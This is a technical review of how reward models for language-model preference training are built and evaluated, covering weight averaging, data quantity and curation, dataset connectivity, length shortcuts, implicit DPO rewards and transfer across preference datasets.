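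The method also worked when Yang and colleagues used reward models to choose responses. They trained proxy reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model, then used each proxy to pick the best of up to 405 responses. The gold score rose by about 1.5 with the regularised Mistral proxy and by 0.5 with the ordinary one. When they flipped a quarter of the training labels, overoptimisation was more severe with most of the other proxies, but the gold score still rose by over 1.0 with the regularised one, without a significant decline. However, the flips were random, which is probably the mildest kind of label noise, and the largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

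### Averaging the weights of several models

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, train several reward models from the same starting network and average their parameters. If there are M models with parameters θ₁ to θ_M, the final model's parameters are

θ = (θ₁ + … + θ_M) / M.

The models differ in their training settings, so they should memorise somewhat different details. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, and a typing error has a weight of 1 in one of five models and 0 in the others. Averaging the models reduces that weight to 0.2, while a feature with a weight of 1 in all five keeps its full weight. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single network, whereas an ensemble of reward models has to run every member. The shared starting point matters because averaging the parameters of unrelated networks generally produces one that doesn't work.

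Averaging can't remove an error that every model learns, and the models all learn from the same preference data. Montti writes in *Search Engine Journal* that the method doesn't completely remove spurious correlations or biases in that data.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested weight averaging and two other methods in a setting where all the reward models scored biased responses above unbiased ones. During reinforcement learning, the share of biased responses rose with all three methods, but much faster with weight averaging. In best-of-N sampling, the three methods gave nearly identical results. Developers should therefore not expect averaging to correct a general fault in the labels. The result is not evidence that averaging fails against memorisation, because the bias was a pattern that the models shared.

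### One score for each response

An ordinary reward model must give each response a single score, and this restriction can reduce overfitting. If A scores 2 above B and B scores 1 above C, A must score 3 above C. A more general preference model takes both responses as input and can judge each pair separately. It can represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but it may need more labels.

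Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, illustrate this with K responses to one prompt and n independent labels for every pair. They assume that the true preferences fit a single reward per response and that the probability of preferring response i to response j is

P(i preferred to j) = ½ + r(i) − r(j),

with rewards between −¼ and ¼ that sum to zero. This is a straight-line version of the Bradley–Terry model's logistic curve.

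A model that judges each pair separately can only use that pair's n labels, so its estimate is the share of them that favour i. A model with one score per response can estimate r(i) from all the comparisons that involve i, by adding up how far the response's win rate against each rival differs from ½ and dividing the total by K. Formenti and colleagues derive a limit on the largest error over all pairs that each method stays within with probability 1 − δ:

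- separate judgements: √( log(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n) )
- one score per response: √( 2(K − 1) × log(2K/δ) / (nK²) )

With nine responses, 100 labels per pair and δ at 0.05, the limits are 19 and 11 percentage points. With 100 responses, they are 25 and 4. The ratio of the first limit to the second grows roughly with the square root of the number of responses, K.

The actual errors could be smaller than these upper limits, but a direct calculation leads to a similar conclusion. When the true probabilities are near ½, pooling divides the standard error of each estimated probability by √(K/2). With nine responses (K = 9), the standard error falls from 5.0 to 2.4 percentage points.

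The advantage assumes that one score per response can describe the true preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 60%. The pooled estimate gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so it stays wrong by 10 percentage points however many labels the developer collects. Separate judgements of each pair converge on the correct 60%. Formenti and colleagues present this as a heuristic argument and don't test it by training both kinds of model on the same labels.

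The example also has limited relevance to datasets with only two responses per prompt (K = 2), because each prompt then has only one pair and there is nothing to pool. If no response appears in more than one comparison, a model with one score per response can fit any set of labels, including every mislabelled pair. Such a model can still learn from other prompts through features that many responses share, but so can a network that compares the two responses directly.

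## How much does more data help?

Smoothing labels, filtering comparisons and regularising the network all help a developer get more out of a fixed set of comparisons. The developer can instead collect more comparisons. How much this helps depends on how many they already have, how large the model is, and whether the new labels reflect the preferences that the test measures.

### Doubling the data and doubling the model

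In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people would prefer. The training sets ranged from 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

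Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons is three doublings, which added about 3.3 points. The range of model sizes covers 6.3 doublings, which added about 11 points. At these rates, a developer would need three times as many comparisons to match the gain from doubling the model's size. A larger model needs no extra labels, but it takes more compute every time it scores a response. Annotators spent thousands of hours labelling the training set for Stiennon and colleagues.

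A constant gain per doubling means each new comparison raises accuracy by less than the one before. Adding 1,000 comparisons to 8,000 raises accuracy by 0.19 points, but adding 1,000 to 64,000 raises it by only 0.02.

If the trend continued, three more doublings, from 64,000 to 512,000 comparisons, would add another 3.3 points of accuracy. But disagreement between annotators limits how accurate a model can get. Suppose a model has reached 70% with 64,000 comparisons and the limit is 80%. At 1.1 points per doubling, it would reach the limit after about nine doublings, at roughly 35 million comparisons, so the gains must start shrinking before then. In the 2020 experiments, the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single human.

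These rates come from one task and one family of models. A gain of 1.1 points is smaller than the standard error of an accuracy measured on 1,000 comparisons, so the trend across the whole range is more reliable than any single gain.

### The first 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data in their 2022 gold-model simulation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the held-out loss was barely better than chance at every model size. Above that, all models improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

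Larger models did not pass the threshold much earlier than smaller ones. This is surprising because a larger language model starts with better features and should need fewer examples to learn which matter. Gao and colleagues say that the result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artefact of their set-up. The figure of 2,000 is therefore a weak guide for other models.

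The threshold reflects a lack of information in small datasets rather than too few updates to the network. Gao and colleagues tested this by training for four epochs instead of one, which quadrupled the number of updates without adding any data. The gold score of the optimised responses did not change. One epoch on four times as much data, which involves the same number of updates, did substantially better.

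Counting wins and losses shows why new comparisons help when repeated ones don't. Suppose that exactly one response in every pair has some useful feature, and that this response wins 52% of the time. In 2,000 comparisons, it will win 80 more times than it loses on average. A useless feature will typically have a difference of about 45 between its wins and losses by chance. Among thousands of features, many useless ones will look as good as the useful one. With 8,000 different comparisons, the useful feature's lead grows to 320 and the typical chance difference only to 89. Going through the original 2,000 four times also produces a lead of 320, but it raises the chance difference to 179, so the useful feature stands out no better than before.

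Chance differences arise even though the gold model's labels had no noise, because the two responses in a pair differ in many ways. But a network trained repeatedly on noise-free comparisons has no wrong labels to memorise, so the experiment doesn't show that repetition is harmless with human labels.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Few developers can pay for millions of human labels. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead used votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They paired answers to the same question and marked the one with more net votes as preferred, counting the asker's acceptance as an extra upvote. This gave them about 15 million pairs. They trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on these pairs for one epoch and measured the log loss on 12 other test sets during training.

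The effect of more data depended on what the test measured, as the table shows.

| Kind of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: spotting planted errors, or polished answers that miss the point | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective: mathematics, code, knowledge and precise instructions | No improvement on any test | Weak improvement on two tests, rising loss on some harder ones | Loss falls on all tests |
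| Subjective: which response people or GPT-4 preferred | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement | No lasting improvement |

Where the loss fell, it roughly followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. On the objective tests, millions of comparisons clearly helped the largest model but brought the smallest no improvement, so data and model size are not interchangeable.

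More data can help a model learn about matters of taste. Accuracy on held-out StackExchange pairs, which are labelled by people's votes, rose with more data and larger models. Accuracy also rose on the summaries that Stiennon's annotators compared, which were a matter of judgement too. In both cases, the training and test labels came from the same source. The subjective tests in the table used other people's choices, or GPT-4's, so learning more about StackExchange voters did not necessarily help.

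Wang and colleagues think that length is part of the mismatch. Early in training, their models correctly ranked 82% of the held-out pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which voters preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed roughly level, while the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The models therefore learned almost immediately to favour longer answers, and used most of the later data to learn the exceptions. As they came to rely less on length, they did worse on tests whose annotators favoured long answers.

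Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same bias on a smaller scale. When annotators improved a summary by making it shorter, their 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The forum results suggest that more data can weaken such a bias, as long as the data contain enough exceptions.

Length doesn't fully explain the results. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model beat the middle one on two of three subjective test sets, but further training still brought no improvement. Uniform overconfidence can't be the reason, because the adjustment also rescales the scores to minimise the loss. Wang and colleagues leave open why further training didn't help.

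The forum-trained models were more useful as a starting point. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on three smaller datasets, starting from either a plain Qwen model or one already trained on the forum pairs. The table shows the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter versions after the adjustment for length and formatting. The objective columns average the paper's eight objective tests. The last two columns show agreement with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots.

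| Dataset | Comparisons | Objective, plain start | Objective, forum start | Arena votes, plain start | Arena votes, forum start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 69.7% | 74.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 72.2% | 75.5% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 78.1% | 79.0% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Adding the forum pairs raised scores on the objective tests by 5.2 points when there were 7,000 ordinary comparisons, but by only 0.8 points when there were 800,000. The model trained on 15 million forum pairs and the smallest dataset still did worse than the model trained only on the largest. Comparisons from a distant source can partly make up for a shortage of closer ones, but here a much smaller number of closer ones helped more.

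The three datasets come from different sources, so the rows don't form a learning curve. Trained people labelled HelpSteer2 carefully, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. This may be why fourteen times as many comparisons added only 0.4 points of agreement with Arena votes. But on one test of harmlessness, the model trained on 800,000 comparisons scored 60.5%, nine points below the model trained on 7,000.

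### Size against curation

Public datasets now contain tens of millions of comparisons, many of them labelled by language models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million from more than 40 sources. They tested the effect of quantity on an early version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million of these with their original labels produced a model no better than one trained on the seed data alone, which came from the team's earlier set of about 80,000 comparisons. When the team curated the pairs first, scores kept rising as the data grew.

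To curate the data, people first checked a small set of labels, using search engines and other tools. The team then trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the human-checked pairs. For each pair the model got wrong, the system retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Several language models labelled these pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. After eight rounds, which produced about a million pairs, the team curated the rest automatically. It kept a pair's label if it matched the preference of the best reward model so far, and otherwise used the language models to relabel the pair. A second filter used a reward model trained only on human-checked labels.

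Random mistakes probably don't explain why the uncurated data did so little. If a share f of the labels is wrong at random, a useful feature's lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2f while the chance differences stay about the same. A developer then needs 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many comparisons to learn as much about the feature, which is 4 times as many if 25% of the labels are wrong and 25 times as many if 40% are. So 12 million comparisons with 40% random errors should be as informative as about 480,000 clean ones, six times the size of the earlier dataset. More likely, many of the wrong labels followed a pattern, or the comparisons had little to do with what the benchmarks tested.

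The discarded pairs, in which people or language models had judged the rejected response better, support the first explanation. When Liu and colleagues swapped the labels on these pairs and put them back into training, scores improved at every stage. Swapping would not have helped if the original labels had been right as often as wrong.

Human checking contributed most of the improvement in the first round of curation. Human curation raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, while filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1. In a separate experiment, scores rose as annotators received more information and tools. The seed model scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. Adding written guidance for each pair raised it to 72.1, and the full protocol with search engines and other tools raised it to 74.2. The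 three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the first gain may be due to chance, but the last is too large for that.

A model with 8 billion parameters beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion, after training on only 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early mixture. The remaining data still helped. The final 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on 26 million curated pairs, averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks. The team's 2024 model, which started from the same Llama model and used about 80,000 pairs, averaged 69.1%. The difference works out to 2.0 points per doubling of the data, but this overstates the effect of quantity alone because the quality of the labels also changed.

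The same paper has a newer measurement of the effect of model size. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same 26 million pairs, averaged 70.9%, 75.2%, 77.8% and 79.3%. The gain per doubling of model size fell from 2.9 points to 2.1 and then 1.5, similar to Stiennon's 1.8. The choice of starting model mattered more than another doubling would have, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 6.5 points higher than the Qwen model of the same size.

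### What theory predicts

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the simplest case is a single pair of responses that n annotators compare. If the better response wins with probability p, the standard error of the fitted margin is approximately

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)).

With a true margin of 1, the standard error of the estimated margin is 0.23 for 100 comparisons, 0.07 for 1,000 and 0.02 for 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

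Suppose that a reward model's score is a weighted sum of d features, that some set of weights gives exactly the true rewards, and that the model is fitted to n comparisons, with n much larger than d. By standard statistical theory, its expected log loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by about d/(2n). The hidden state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has 4,096 numbers. If training changed only the weights on those numbers and left the rest of the network fixed, the excess would be about 0.032 with 64,000 comparisons and 0.016 with 128,000.

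This formula covers only the error from having a finite sample. More data won't reduce the error that remains when the features can't represent what annotators prefer. For example, the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' frozen language model was the same with 400,000 comparisons as with 40,000. The formula also gives an average over the training source, so the error can be far larger for kinds of response that the source rarely produces.

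Training the whole network lets it learn better features, but the formula then stops working. With 8 billion adjustable parameters and 26 million comparisons, d/(2n) is 154, more than 200 times the loss from predicting 50% for every comparison. Real reward models do much better, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much a network that starts from a trained language model has to learn from its comparisons.

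PAC-Bayes bounds take another approach. They apply to models that make random predictions, and replace the parameter count with the KL divergence between a distribution chosen before training and the one the model ends up with. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, derive such a bound for a new kind of reward model. Instead of fixed features, their network produces a probability distribution over the features of each response, and another over the importance of objectives such as honesty and helpfulness for each prompt. The score depends on random draws from these distributions. With probability at least 1 − δ, according to their Theorem 5.1,

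expected error ≤ training error + √( (D + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 × ln N + 8) / (2N − 1) ),

where N is the number of comparisons and the errors are shares of pairs ranked wrongly. D measures how far the network's distributions have moved from starting distributions that ignore the text.

D is a sum over all the training comparisons, so it grows with N. If each comparison contributes k nats on average, the last term stays above √(k/2) however much data the developer collects. If D were zero, the term would be only 1.7 percentage points with 64,000 comparisons and δ at 0.05. The penalty can be small only if k is close to zero, and then the scores hardly depend on the text. This condition also applies to Liu and colleagues' claim that a large enough sample leaves only a small penalty.

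The bound can never guarantee better accuracy than guessing. If the distributions ignored the text, the features of both responses would come from the same distribution, and the model would be wrong at least half the time. By Pinsker's inequality, moving a distribution by k nats changes the probability of any event by at most √(k/2), so the training error is at least 0.5 − √(k/2). The bound adds a penalty larger than √(k/2) to this error, so it always exceeds 0.5. The paper reports no numerical value for the bound. Its experiments are better evidence for the method, which reached 92.4% accuracy on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model.

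A held-out set gives a usable number for a large network, which neither formula does. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any model, whatever its size, provided that the developer hasn't used the held-out comparisons for training or for any choice. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the developer can be 95% confident that the expected accuracy is no more than 3.9 percentage points below the measured accuracy. To find out what more data would add, a developer can train on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the existing comparisons, and check whether the held-out score is still rising.

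## Why does the variety of the data matter, and what happens on unfamiliar text?

A dataset of 36,000 comparisons could come from 1,000 prompts with nine ranked responses each, or from 36,000 prompts with two responses each. The first dataset contains 9,000 different responses and the second 72,000. Datasets with the same number of comparisons can also differ in which models wrote the responses and how many people judged them. These differences affect what a reward model can learn and how well it performs on text unlike its training data.

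### What the count leaves out

A reward model learns when a rule applies by training on a wide range of prompts. If every prompt is harmless, annotators will prefer direct answers over evasive ones, and the model cannot learn that a dangerous prompt reverses this preference.

Several responses to one prompt show the network different ways of answering the same question. The pairs from a ranking are quick to collect but largely redundant. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore compare long rankings with single pairs at equal cost rather than at an equal number of pairs.

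The models that write the responses determine which differences annotators judge. If one weak model writes every response, annotators rarely compare two good answers, so the reward model trains on few such comparisons. Also, if one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward model can predict every label from differences in the two models' phrasing.

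Annotators' personal tastes average out only as the number of annotators grows. Suppose the weight each annotator gives to length varies around the population average with a standard deviation of s. If m annotators share the labelling equally, the average weight in the dataset has a standard error of s/√m. This is 0.5s with four annotators and 0.16s with forty, however many comparisons each labels. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models were 2.8 percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of annotators left out of training, so such tastes matter even among people following the same instructions.

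The cleanest way to measure each effect is to fix the number of comparisons and vary only the prompts, the responses per prompt, the writers or the annotators. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) used 10,000 comparisons from each source, but the sources could differ in all four ways at once. They also proposed a measure of how well a source's comparisons prepare a reward model for a particular test.

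### How comparisons connect responses

Suppose annotators compare response A with B and response C with D, all to the same prompt. The labels show which response is better within each pair, but not how A compares with C. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D leaves the margin within each pair unchanged, so the log loss stays the same. More labels on the same two pairs, however many, would not show how A compares with C.

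Pukdee and colleagues call the missing property connectivity. Take any two scoring rules, f and g, that the network could learn, and calculate

The variety of the training data can be measured with a ratio that compares how much two reward models, f and g, disagree on the training comparisons with how much they disagree on the test prompts. The numerator is the squared difference between the margin under f and the margin under g, averaged over the training comparisons. The denominator is the variance of f − g across responses to a prompt, averaged over the test prompts.

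The numerator measures how much the two rules differ on the training comparisons, and the denominator measures how much they differ on the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all pairs of rules. If it is zero, two rules can match on every training comparison and still differ on the test responses.

For example, take three responses, A, B and C, that are equally likely to appear in the test and whose scores training can set freely. If half the comparisons are between A and B and half are between B and C, connectivity is 1.5. Dividing the same number of comparisons equally among all three pairs raises it to 3. Comparing only A and B lowers it to zero, because C's score could be anything.

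Most responses in text data appear only once, so comparisons have to be connected through shared features. If a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, connectivity is low when some combination of features barely differs between the two responses in each training pair. For example, if paired responses never differ in politeness, the data can't determine the weight on politeness.

Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in a reward model's margins. The limit shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, and is inversely proportional to connectivity. A moderate error may not change the ranking if the true margin is large. In simulations with 16 items, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. That makes sense, because connectivity describes the rules that are hardest to tell apart, and the true rule may not be one of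 them.

For a test on real data, the team froze a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and trained only a linear scoring layer on top, using 10,000 pairs from one of four datasets. They tested every version on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, which a Skywork reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
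| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Reward models trained on the same number of comparisons differed in accuracy by up to 8 points. Stiennon and colleagues found a gain of 1.1 points per doubling of the data. At that rate, closing an 8-point gap would take more than a hundred times as much data, though the rate comes from a different task.

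If margins alone determined accuracy, SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, would rank last. Its high connectivity can explain why it beat HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets with many comparisons about safety, on a test of general instructions. But four datasets are very few for separating the effects of margins and connectivity, and PKU-SafeRLHF led to no lower accuracy than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. SHP may also have done better simply because its questions and answers look more like UltraFeedback's, and that similarity is much of what connectivity measures here.

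### Length as a shortcut

A reward model can also learn the wrong rule from features that do vary. Annotators often prefer the longer of two responses because it contains more useful information. A model that scores length will predict many of their choices without learning to recognise useful information. Length is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the labels in this source but is not what the developer wants to reward.

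Randomly splitting the data into training and held-out sets cannot reveal that a reward model relies on a shortcut, such as response length, because the shortcut predicts the labels equally well in both sets. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs. One reward model is right on 70% of pairs, whichever response they preferred. Another is right on 80% of pairs where they preferred the longer response and 55% where they preferred the shorter one. Both models have a held-out accuracy of 70%, so the developer has to measure accuracy separately on the two groups of pairs to tell them apart.

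In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied 7-billion-parameter Llama reward models trained on three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to questions, and Stack has 100,000 pairs labelled by StackExchange votes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs in which a language model wrote one response when prompted for a good answer and the other when prompted for a bad one. The table shows how often the preferred response was longer, and how the reward models changed after the team balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. The correlations are between score and length among eight responses to the same prompt.

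| Dataset | Longer response preferred | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Accuracy after balancing | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70.0% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80.0% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

A slight preference for longer responses in the data became a strong one in the reward models. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer response correctly predicts only 55.7% of the labels, yet length can account for roughly half of the variation in the reward models' scores.

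Balancing lowered held-out accuracy by 7 to 9 points on each dataset. Some of the loss must come from having fewer comparisons, but most of it probably comes from testing the balanced models on data that still favoured longer responses. A developer who chose between the two versions by held-out accuracy would keep the one that relied more on length on all three datasets.

Balancing hardly changed the correlation with length on RLCD. To find out why the correlation persists, Singhal and colleagues tracked the margin of each training comparison over several epochs. Most margins stayed near zero. The large positive margins were mainly on pairs where annotators had preferred the longer response, and the large negative ones were mainly on pairs where they had preferred the shorter. The models had therefore learned length from a minority of easy examples, and balancing the totals does not necessarily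 change which examples are easy.

Adding artificial pairs worked better. The team took a response that annotators had rejected and marked it as better than a response to a different prompt. Length does little to distinguish the responses in these pairs, so the network has to check whether a response fits its prompt. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, with no loss of accuracy.

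The team also trained policies with a reward that depended only on length. Language models preferred these policies to the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, almost the same as the 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the learned reward models. The judges may themselves have favoured length, so these figures are weak evidence that longer answers were better. But by this measure, the learned reward models had little advantage over rewarding length alone.

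The *WorldPM* experiments on forum votes suggest that more data can weaken the shortcut, but the bias is still present in common datasets. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how often the preferred response is longer in six datasets. It is longer in 56–59% of pairs in the three datasets about helpfulness, but in only 34–43% in the three about harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the better response. Always choosing the longer response would be right on 59% of the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data and on 34% of those in RAIL, one of the harmlessness datasets.

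### Mixing sources

Combining sources can correct both problems. Suppose the pairs in one dataset differ only in correctness and those in another differ only in tone. Neither dataset alone can determine how much both features matter, so each has a connectivity of zero for a test in which both vary. A mixture of the two has positive connectivity, even with no more comparisons in total.

Mixing datasets can also remove a shortcut, such as judging responses by their length. In an equal mixture of Anthropic's helpfulness data and RAIL, the preferred response would be longer in 46.5% of pairs, so length alone would tell the network almost nothing about which response was preferred. The network could still learn to favour long answers to harmless questions and short answers to dangerous ones, which is closer to what annotators want but still depends on length.

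Malik and colleagues' results on RewardBench 2 fit this account. For every starting model they tried, reward models trained on a mixture of the Skywork and Tulu data scored higher than those trained on either alone. The mixture also contains more comparisons, so the higher scores could come from variety, quantity or both. A developer could test the effect of variety by keeping the total number of comparisons fixed and taking half from each source.

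### Reward models that depend on exact wording

How a network computes its score also affects how well it copes with new text. The reward models described so far use an extra layer that turns the network's hidden state into a score. But any language model trained on comparisons can also serve as an implicit reward model, with the reward

r(x, y) = β × log(probability of y after training / probability of y before training),

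where x is the prompt, y the response and β a positive constant. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to reinforcement learning, trains a language model on comparisons through this formula. The two kinds of reward model can start from the same network and minimise the same log loss on the same data.

Implicit reward models are nevertheless usually less accurate on held-out comparisons. Razin and colleagues traced this to the models' dependence on particular words. The mechanism is easiest to see when every response is a single word and the hidden states are fixed. Training on a comparison in which "yes" beats "no" makes the network more likely to write "yes" and less likely to write "no", but it doesn't change the parameters for "sure" and "nope". The probabilities of those two words can change only by the same factor, so their rewards stay equal. The implicit reward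 model therefore gets 50% accuracy on comparisons between words that never appeared in training, however long it trains.

Training changes an ordinary reward model's scores along the direction that separates the hidden states for "yes" and "no". If the hidden state for "sure" is on the same side as the one for "yes", the score of "sure" rises too. Razin and colleagues prove that, after enough training, such a model ranks new words correctly if the direction that best separates the training examples also ranks them correctly.

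With longer responses, an implicit reward model can do even worse than guessing, because raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of others that mean the same thing. The team trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer four sentences that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy on those sentences. On paraphrases of them, the ordinary models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%.

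A test with eight fixed sentences is extreme, so the team also used realistic datasets and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracies.

| Training data | Test | Ordinary reward models | Implicit reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held out from the same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
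| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held out from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results on RewardMATH are the most striking. Both kinds of model were almost perfect on held-out problems, but the implicit models did little better than chance on mathematics from another source. The third row shows the reverse pattern, with implicit reward models 10 points more accurate than ordinary ones on mathematics and code after training on general chat. Razin and colleagues do not explain this reversal. Their results support the claim that implicit reward models cope worse with new wording, but not necessarily with new subjects.

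Ordinary reward models also did worse, losing almost 9 points when the responses were paraphrased or translated, although the meaning was supposed to stay the same. Some of this loss may reflect weaker performance in French and Spanish.

Implicit reward models can learn to judge responses without learning to write good ones. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. Their implicit models recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but never wrote one. This counts against other researchers' suggestion that implicit reward models struggle because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them.

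### From one preference dataset to another

Le and colleagues measured how well reward models transfer between datasets with the same broad aim. They were studying weak-to-strong training, in which a small reward model labels comparisons and a larger one learns from those labels. This imitates, on a small scale, people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The small models had 1 to 2 billion parameters and the large ones 8 billion. The team also trained large reference models on the datasets' original labels. The table shows the accuracy of the reference models built from Llama on three helpfulness datasets.

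| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic's data | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On each test, the model trained on data from the same source was the most accurate, and training on a different source lowered accuracy by 4 to 12 points. More data did not make up for the difference in source. Anthropic's training set is more than six times as large as HelpSteer3's, but the model trained on it was 11.5 points less accurate on the HelpSteer3 test than the model trained on HelpSteer3.

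A preference for longer responses is unlikely to be the main cause, because annotators chose the longer response about equally often in all three datasets. But the datasets differ in almost every other way. The average prompt has 565 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic's data, and the average preferred response has 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data. People chose between two responses for Anthropic's data, several people graded the preferences in HelpSteer3, and GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which difference matters most.

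Their main claim is that a large model's success on data from its training source can hide failure elsewhere. For example, a Qwen model trained on a smaller model's labels for Anthropic's harmlessness data beat the smaller model by 1.5 points on held-out comparisons from that source, but by only 0.5 on RAIL. This is not the general pattern in their results, however. With the standard training method, the large model beat the small one in 22 of 24 tests on other datasets, and its average advantage on those tests was 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 on its own source.

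The more serious failure is that both models do poorly on unfamiliar data. On datasets they had not trained on, the large models were on average 6.4 points less accurate than the reference models trained on those datasets. Switching to the original labels of their own source closed only 1.2 points of this gap. The other 5.2 points come from the change of dataset, so better labels for the same comparisons would not have helped much.

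Early stopping recovered some of the loss. In one experiment, Le and colleagues trained a large Llama model for three epochs on HelpSteer3, using labels from a smaller model. Choosing a checkpoint by validation performance on HelpSteer3 instead of the final one raised accuracy on Anthropic's data from 54.4% to 56.8%, and on UltraFeedback from 68.7% to 70.2%. Fitting the training data less closely therefore improved accuracy on other datasets, but the model was still 16 points behind the reference model on Anthropic's data. In a similar experiment with Qwen, the large model with early stopping was worse than the small one even on HelpSteer3.

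The team's own method, ANCHOR, penalises the network when its hidden states for a response move away from those of the original language model. The idea is similar to Yang and colleagues' text-generation loss. In the Llama experiment, ANCHOR raised accuracy to 61.2% on Anthropic's data and 71.8% on UltraFeedback. Averaged over all the experiments, it reduced the gap on other datasets from 6.4 points to 5.5. The improvement in the Llama experiment is larger partly because the team chose the strength of the penalty there, though they chose it by validation accuracy on HelpSteer3 and not on the other datasets.

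### When different users want different answers

Most preference data teaches a reward model what people like on average, but users can want opposite things from the same kind of response. A lawyer may want a precise definition of armed robbery, while someone running a workshop for teenagers wants a casual explanation. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a test of whether reward models follow such differences.

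The test has 1,097 items. For each, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote four prompts, each designed to make a different response the best fit, and two paraphrases of each prompt. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank an item's responses the same way every time, so it would pick the best response for one prompt in four and get half of all pairs right.

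Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and ways of using them. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series was the most accurate on pairs, at 70.0%. It picked the best of the four responses 49.2% of the time. A 235-billion-parameter language model, prompted to rank the responses, did so 49.3% of the time. The difference is far smaller than the sampling error of up to 1.5 points.

The Skywork model was trained on 26 million curated pairs but still did not reliably follow users' stated preferences, perhaps because few of those comparisons reverse when the prompt asks for a different style. For a model to learn this, the data should include the same two responses under different prompts, with each response preferred under one of them.

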